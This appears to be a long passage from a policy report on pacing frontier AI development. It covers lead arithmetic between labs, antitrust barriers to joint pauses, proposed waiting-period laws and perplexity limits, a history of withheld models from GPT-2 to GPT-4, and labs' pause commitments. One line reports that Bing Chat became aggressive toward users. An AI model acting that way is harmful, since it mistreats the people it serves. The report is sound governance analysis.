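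The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the review could become compulsory in practice. Customers and courts may come to expect every serious developer to take part once the government has a test, a review period and a list of trusted partners. That would make it harder for a company to rush out a dangerous model. But the review would start no more than 30 days before outsiders got the model, when most of the training would be over.

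## Why a national lead does not give each company time to spare

Washington has mostly left AI companies to decide for themselves whether to slow down. A company that slows down will be overtaken by an American rival before a Chinese one. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race that close.

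### Two American companies and a Chinese follower

Suppose American company A is four weeks ahead of American company B and 30 weeks ahead of Chinese company C. The table shows what happens if one or both of the American companies stop training for six weeks while C continues at the same speed.

| Who waits | Order of the American companies | American lead over C | Delay before anyone reaches the next level of capability |
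|---|---|---|---|
| No one | A ahead by 4 weeks | 30 weeks | None |
| Only A | B ahead by 2 weeks | 26 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Only B | A ahead by 10 weeks | 30 weeks | None |
| Both | A ahead by 4 weeks | 24 weeks | 6 weeks |

If only A waits, B gains the most, because it takes first place. C gains six weeks on A but only four on the best American company, which is now B. A's wait delays the frontier by four weeks instead of six, since B reaches the next level four weeks after A would have. However long A waits, it can't delay the frontier by more than its lead over B.

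If both companies wait, the United States gives up more of its lead, but neither company falls behind the other. Supporters of a lead have this kind of slowdown in mind, but each company would do better commercially by carrying on while the other waited. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people each gain by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did.

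If chip export controls put C a year behind, A and B could wait together for longer, but A would still be only four weeks ahead of B and would lose first place if it waited six weeks alone.

Losing first place for even two weeks may matter to a company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Amodei also wants to be in front because he thinks a responsible company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

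If A waits alone, its own models may become safer, a benefit the table leaves out. That is worth something even if B carries on, since one company's agents can do serious damage. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma at all. He argues that the danger is now so great that it is rational to stop alone, and that each company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree that things had reached that point, but the Hugging Face attack had made him much less confident of that.

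### The July letter

Most people at the companies who want a slowdown want a coordinated one. On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 eventually signed it. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

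The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, which is less than the headlines suggested. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* prints the request in full. Someone could sign it and still oppose slowing down that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

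### Why an agreement might be illegal

The companies could agree to slow down, but federal law may forbid the most useful kind of cooperation. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could check. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together to avoid a catastrophe.

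Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering any justification. A deal between competitors to limit output is a classic example, and a joint pause is a deal between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

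The risk depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers are told and stop work on similar models.
3. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
4. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

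Companies that promise each other to stop take a high legal risk, while a company that decides for itself takes little, because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts with the same outside auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties help make a pause believable, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

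Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust suit. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. Even so, the companies could spend years in court and have to pay three times the damages.

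The government could reduce this risk without a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and they could say when they would judge a joint pause by the rule of reason. Lawfare suggested something similar for safety research in March. But state attorneys general could still sue, because federal enforcement policy doesn't bind them.

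Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, proposes a stronger waiver, modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Under a narrow exemption from antitrust law, the companies would form a consortium that could pay for independent evaluators, set standards and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond would deal with China only after the American companies had solved the problem among themselves.

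A waiver lets companies slow down together but doesn't require them to. Permission alone might be enough for one short delay. If a third American company is 12 weeks behind A, then A and B can wait six weeks and stay ahead of it even if it refuses to join. If they wait another six weeks, it catches up with A and passes B.

### Amodei's case for a law

A law requiring companies to slow down would cover those that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and companies obeying it wouldn't be conspiring with each other. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, though in June he thought it the least likely one in the near term.

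In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each company would admit independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging" and needed government support. By November he was asking for legislation. He argued that the public would be in danger if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

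His November essay proposes five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more capable one. An agency could extend the wait.
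5. A company can't train or deploy more capable models until its safeguards meet a matching standard.

The law would be a minimum. States could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). This principle best fits the problem of companies A and B. If both have to wait 90 days after finishing a model, A still starts using its model four weeks before B. Neither company has to trust the other, and China gains on both equally.

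This works only if the law covers both models. According to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, but only for models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, B could finish a model slightly weaker than A's, use it immediately and overtake A. A law would work better if it covered every model above a fixed level of capability.

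Other proposals give officials more direct control. Amodei has suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could halt a dangerous release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body that reviews models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Such a body would mainly delay releases. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders goes furthest and would permanently outlaw superintelligence (Common Dreams).

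The government could also take charge of the companies' computing power, as it does in the slowdown ending of "AI 2027". That would end the race between American companies, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled the combined project. Any of these measures would meet economic resistance, because roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios.

### Limits on capability

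A rule that links capability to safety needs a way to measure capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text after the first stage of its training. A lower perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.

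If these are natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for the correct next piece rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of around 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to not crossing a set limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

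On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They believe that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding, but they would let the limits change as safety techniques improved. Reece thinks Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it becomes.

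A waiting period delays A and B equally, but a fixed limit stops A first. B catches up after four weeks, and C after 30 weeks if it keeps going at the same speed. If researchers need more than 30 weeks to reach the safety milestone, the US loses its lead, and C can cross the limit unless China has adopted it too. A fixed limit is therefore much riskier without an agreement with Beijing, unless researchers can reach the milestone within a few months.

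Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of capability. Pachocki concedes that companies use different test data and that teaching a model to reason makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be useful but weaker than other pacing proposals, partly because companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could be just as capable.

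Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, though he too pointed out that perplexity ignores the later stages of training. He described the plan as something each company could adopt on its own. This would be legally safer than companies promising each other to stop, but each would be free to drop the plan.

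### Objections to coordinated pacing

The July letter drew immediate criticism. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints about regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and the complaint that it is odd for companies to ask Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. It says all of these have some merit.

Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that large companies can afford many lawyers and would write the rules to keep others out. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it (Freedom Bunker). This objection is stronger against audits and paperwork, which big companies can easily afford, than against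 a 90-day wait, which would hurt the leading companies most. Letting states pass stricter laws would also make it harder for companies to control the rules by winning over a single regulator.

Coordination also concentrates power. Mowshowitz accepts that pacing requires some group to steer AI development and that there is reason to worry about who would be in it. He answers that a race with nobody in charge could end with one company, or its AI systems, far ahead of everyone else. Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so an agreement that kept the leading companies in their current order would have a drawback even if it made AI safer.

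Checking compliance may be the hardest practical problem. Tech Trenches points out that no one outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it delayed, and that the company decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from its 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could check such things, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. Competitors need this information as much as the public does, because a company has little reason to wait if it can't tell whether its rivals are waiting.

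One complaint is that companies are asking to be forced to do what they could do alone. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals did too. Tech Trenches described this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The companies can reasonably reply that A can delay the frontier by only four weeks on its own, however long it stops. But A could wait three weeks and still be first. If its leaders really believe that their next model might be catastrophic, making it safer is worth two weeks in second place, and they don't need a law or an antitrust waiver to wait that long.

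## Models held back while ahead, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Between 2019 and early 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each kept a language model from the public when nobody else offered anything as good, though no law or agreement required them to. They delayed only the releases and generally kept training bigger models in the meantime. Their leads were over other American companies, and none of the reported reasons for waiting had to do with China, so these cases can't show how a company would use a lead over China.

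### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. It could often write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), co-written by Dario Amodei, warned that people could use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model, its training code and its data. The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

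OpenAI released the rest in stages over the next nine months. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Release | Size | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Some other researchers could copy the full model |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August 2019 | 774 million | More than five groups had copied GPT-2 |
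| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger models |

OpenAI had expected others to copy the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. Soon after the August release, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and notes that the students had never worked on language models before. OpenAI's lead over other publicly available models had lasted about six months.

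OpenAI still waited until 5 November to make the final release (Synced, 2019). Larger models were already public by then, so the delay no longer kept anything dangerous from anyone. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release.

Some of the delay did go to safety research. Academics at Cornell asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version already public scored 6.72, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but thought this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone.

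OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but that it couldn't know about every threat. The delay may have prevented misuse, but it's more likely that the model was never very dangerous, given that the students' copy had been available for more than two months.

Many academics had suspected as much from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described their largely negative reaction, including the charge that OpenAI only wanted media attention. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that OpenAI held GPT-2 back partly as practice for later research with higher stakes.

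Other developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted in August that Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the start-up AI21 had also held back their larger models. OpenAI had no product that depended on releasing its larger models, and hardly any of the others did either.

Delaying GPT-2's release didn't slow the next model. In the February announcement, the researchers wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, and they didn't propose slowing it. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. Members of the team that later founded Anthropic led GPT-3's training.

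### GPT-3

OpenAI never released the GPT-3 model itself to the public. On 11 June 2020, two weeks after describing the model, it began selling access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of releasing them for download. The sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Most organisations couldn't afford to run the models themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse, which would be harder with downloaded models because it couldn't take them back. *Wired*, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial*, described the change since GPT-2 less favourably, summing up the new pitch as "Pay us to put it to work in your business."

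The safety reason had some substance. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, discouraged products that let people generate unlimited text, and cut off users for harassment or spam. This must have cost it some sales. Controlling access was also useful later. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to shut out state-backed hackers who were using its newer models. The companies couldn't have done this if the hackers had had their own copies.

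But revenue, unlike safety, explains why OpenAI kept GPT-3 private after Meta gave researchers a model of the same size in May 2022. By then, keeping it private did less to prevent misuse, and OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full after others matched it. An API lets a company both police its customers and charge them, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between safety and money, and its decision is weak evidence of which it would have chosen.

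OpenAI was probably about a year ahead at this point, since Huawei and AI21 both announced models of roughly GPT-3's size in 2021. There is no sign that OpenAI used this lead to slow down. In May 2020, according to TechTalks, Microsoft had announced one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, built exclusively for OpenAI.

### Google's chatbot

Google kept a chatbot from the general public for about three years. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on the chatbot, called Meena, which Google described in a paper in early 2020 and later developed into LaMDA. They wanted to build it into Google Assistant, offer a public demonstration and let outside researchers try it. Executives repeatedly turned them down, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The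 two left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release on the grounds that the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A spokesman said only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had blocked wider releases "for various reasons".

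Some of those reasons had more to do with embarrassment. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users got it to praise Hitler. In 2020 Google had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said the company fired her over a paper on the risks of language models. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said Google decided against the release after his claims caused controversy inside the company.

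Google also had an unusually large business to protect. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* explained that Google earns money when people click on ads beside search results, and that a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for those ads.

After ChatGPT came out, Google staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that wrong answers posed much more "reputational risk" to Google than to a small start-up, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

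Safety and reputation overlap here, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms both the patient and Google. But the reported worries were about what the chatbot might say. Nobody described executives as afraid of starting a race or losing control of AI, which would have been reasons to slow research as well as releases. Google's research continued. Its researchers gave LaMDA more data and computing power, and in April 2022 the company announced PaLM, a language model about 200 times as large as Meena.

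Outsiders couldn't check how far ahead Google was. TheWrap called LaMDA more capable than ChatGPT, while Google's executives said only that the two had similar capabilities, according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before he ran Microsoft's AI business, later called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" (ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*). If these accounts are right, Google had a head start of at least several months on ChatGPT.

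### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, as part of a policy of being careful about showing off advanced capabilities. It also says Anthropic began to deploy Claude only once the best publicly available models had come closer to matching it. Anthropic made Claude generally available on 14 March 2023, nearly a year after training it.

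Amodei later told Perrigo, for the 2024 *Time* profile *Inside Anthropic*, that he had waited because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months after his decision, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. He suspected that he had been right to wait but called it "not totally clear-cut". In 2026 he said on a podcast that the delay had probably gained the world "a few months" and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, as NDTV reported. Perrigo estimates that the delay cost the company billions of dollars.

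Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in mid-2022 is the best early evidence that a company will give something up for safety because it is ahead. Anthropic cited its lead as part of the explanation it published in March 2023, and the cost of waiting turned out to be very high. Some doubt is reasonable, because Amodei couldn't have known in mid-2022 that a chatbot would be worth billions, so he didn't knowingly give up that much. A company of 50 people would also have struggled to serve millions of users. The story has helped Anthropic's reputation too, although that doesn't make it untrue.

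Supporters of chip controls expect a lead to let companies wait without falling behind. Anthropic's lead was also its reason to wait, because releasing a model better than anything on the market would push others to go faster. Once ChatGPT was out, releasing Claude would add much less pressure, so that reason largely disappeared. A company that follows this logic will keep its best model secret while it is ahead, but it doesn't need to delay training the next one. Anthropic released Claude 2 only four months after the first version.

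Claude was also ahead only of publicly available models. Amodei said on the podcast that a couple of other companies could see how powerful such models were, and Google and OpenAI had strong unreleased models.

### GPT-4 and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude. OpenAI said it had spent more than six of those seven months making the model safer and better aligned. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for forbidden content.

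At least some of the time therefore went to safety work. But much the same training made GPT-4 a better product. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers, which customers want even if they don't worry about catastrophes. Making a model safer and finishing it as a product can involve much of the same work, so we can't tell from the length of the wait which OpenAI cared about more.

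Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how the release might speed up the race between AI companies, according to the document on risks it published with the model. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would reduce this effect. OpenAI released the model without waiting the extra six months.

By then OpenAI had already started the race by releasing a weaker model. In mid-November 2022, while the company was still testing GPT-4, executives told staff to launch a free public chatbot using GPT-3.5 within about two weeks. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that some executives feared a rival would launch a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and also wanted users' feedback to improve GPT-4. ChatGPT went online on 30 November and had a million users within five days.

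Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* a year later that rumours had spread inside OpenAI about a chatbot at Anthropic. If those rumours made OpenAI hurry, Anthropic's restraint achieved less than Amodei hoped when he held Claude back to avoid starting a race. Competitors can be alarmed by a model they have only heard about, and they can't see that its developer has decided to wait.

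### Bing Chat and Bard

ChatGPT changed Google's behaviour within weeks. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, issued a "code red" in December, as *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* recounts. The company told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response, according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2023). It also set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" to speed up approval by the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

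Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Google opened Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, reversing a policy that had lasted about three years.

The problem Dean had described remained. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist, and both companies' February presentations contained factual errors. Google said it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products and, given the excitement, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The executives' fear of embarrassment had been reasonable. After reporters noticed a mistake in an advertisement for Bard, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.

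Bing Chat had worse problems. Users reported that it became aggressive or declared its love for them, and within days Microsoft limited the length of chats. In March Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along, so some of the public had been using a version of the model for five weeks while OpenAI prepared its own release.

### Caution, reputation or unfinished products

The next table compares the five models. The leads are over what the public could get from other companies and are rough.

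| Model | Lead | Wait before public release | Did training of later models slow? | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About six months | Nine months for the full model | No | The end of OpenAI's planned schedule, after others had caught up |
| GPT-3 | About a year | Two weeks for the first customers; no release of the model itself | No | OpenAI had a way to sell access |
| Meena and LaMDA | Possibly more than two years | About three years | No | ChatGPT |
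| First Claude | At least three months | Nearly a year | No sign of it | ChatGPT had narrowed the gap |
| GPT-4 | About a year and a half | Seven months | Possibly, after release | OpenAI considered it ready |

Training continued at full speed, except possibly after GPT-4. In April 2023, responding to an open letter that called for a pause on training more powerful models, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He said the company was busy building other things on top of GPT-4, and he didn't present the gap as a precaution. OpenAI may also have needed more chips.

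Google's long wait fits the reputational explanation better than the idea that a lead makes companies cautious. The company with the most to lose from an embarrassing chatbot waited longest, and Dean gave that risk as the reason. Its sudden change of course is harder to interpret. A company that was careful because it was ahead would hurry when a rival appeared, but so would one protecting its search business. Lemoine had predicted in December 2022 that Google would "bite the bullet" and release LaMDA if ChatGPT became a real threat.

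OpenAI's decision on GPT-3 served both safety and revenue, and the company had nothing to sell when it was cautious with GPT-2. Claude is therefore the only one of these cases in which a company clearly linked its caution to its lead and gave up a lot as a result.

The record better supports a narrower claim, that companies become less careful when they feel a rival close behind. Google sped up its ethics reviews, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in about two weeks. But OpenAI was much further ahead than its executives realised. In November 2022 they already had GPT-4 working internally, and still thought they had to launch something before anyone else did. By Perrigo's account, Anthropic did not release a model that beat GPT-4 by some measures until March 2024, 19 months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

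## Written promises to pause and what became of them

The companies that held back early models decided case by case. Since 2018 several have also made pause commitments, which are published promises to stop training or releasing models if they can't meet stated safety conditions. Outsiders can compare a written promise with what the company does. Some promises are never used because the situations they cover never arise. If such a situation does arise, the company can keep the promise or rewrite it.

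### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a small non-profit laboratory with no products to sell. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

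Under this clause, the company that was behind would stop competing, so the leader could take more time. In the earlier example of two American companies four weeks apart, company A could wait six weeks without losing first place, because company B would be helping it.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, presented the clause as one of three safeguards in the company's structure. The others were a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025, and control by a non-profit that could override commercial interests. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but according to Euronews (2026), the new principles the company published that April leave out the promise to step aside. Altman wrote the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology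 so that nobody has the ring. That answer is hard to reconcile with the clause's promise to help a single project finish first.

OpenAI has never said that the condition was met, though it arguably was. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI had believed this forecast and accepted that Anthropic shared its values, the two-year condition would have been nearly met. But OpenAI could reply that the forecast was wrong or that it was just as close to powerful AI itself. Nobody else could have invoked the clause, because OpenAI was the only judge of a rival's values, caution and chances of success.

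### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

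No leading developer agreed to pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, and it later claimed the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter, and the company released its first model, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI probably stayed within the letter's terms, but the company was also a new competitor. OpenAI said it wasn't training GPT-5, so it may have done roughly what the letter asked without promising to.

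OpenAI was then about a year and a half ahead of what other companies offered the public. It could have promised to wait six months and very likely still have been first. The fact that it didn't is only weak evidence against the idea that a lead produces caution, because few people at OpenAI may have thought that a model slightly better than GPT-4 would be dangerous.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

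In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise is directly relevant to whether time gained by a slowdown would go to safety work, although it wasn't a promise to pause.

The promise covered a fixed amount of compute, so if OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, the team's share would fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never supplied the promised amount.

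OpenAI was well ahead when it made the promise. The people who wanted compute for long-term safety research lost out to colleagues who wanted it for products, and the same could happen during a slowdown.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published its pause commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause requested in the letter would have ended. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety rules.

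Anthropic's commitment to pause did not depend on what rivals did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A year later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

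The commitment was first tested in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also required them if Anthropic couldn't show that a model lacked this ability. Anthropic couldn't rule it out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards. It didn't need to pause because the safeguards were ready.

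But Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet eight days earlier by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, which lists all the changes, justifies this one on the grounds that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before having to meet the standard.

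Anthropic also committed in its 2023 announcement to write the rules for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level in advance, saying that dangerous abilities don't come in neat groups. When it reached ASL-3 two months later, it still hadn't fully specified ASL-4.

Anthropic had also admitted to smaller lapses in 2024. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, so it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says that these lapses posed minimal risk and that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The three-day delay was trivial, but the company again responded to a missed requirement partly by loosening it.

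### OpenAI, Google and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In it, the company promised not to release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk was still "critical". The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with high capability, and also during development for one with critical capability.

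The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI isn't known to have used this clause. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and released it with extra safeguards, so by its own account it kept the promise for high capability. The interruptions to its training in 2026 are a better test of how it responds when danger arises before release.

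Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, likewise said that if a model came close to a dangerous level of capability before safeguards were ready, Google would pause release or development or take other measures, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 Google added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Later that year it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the dangerous level itself. It tested more often, sped up work on safeguards, and kept the model on the market.

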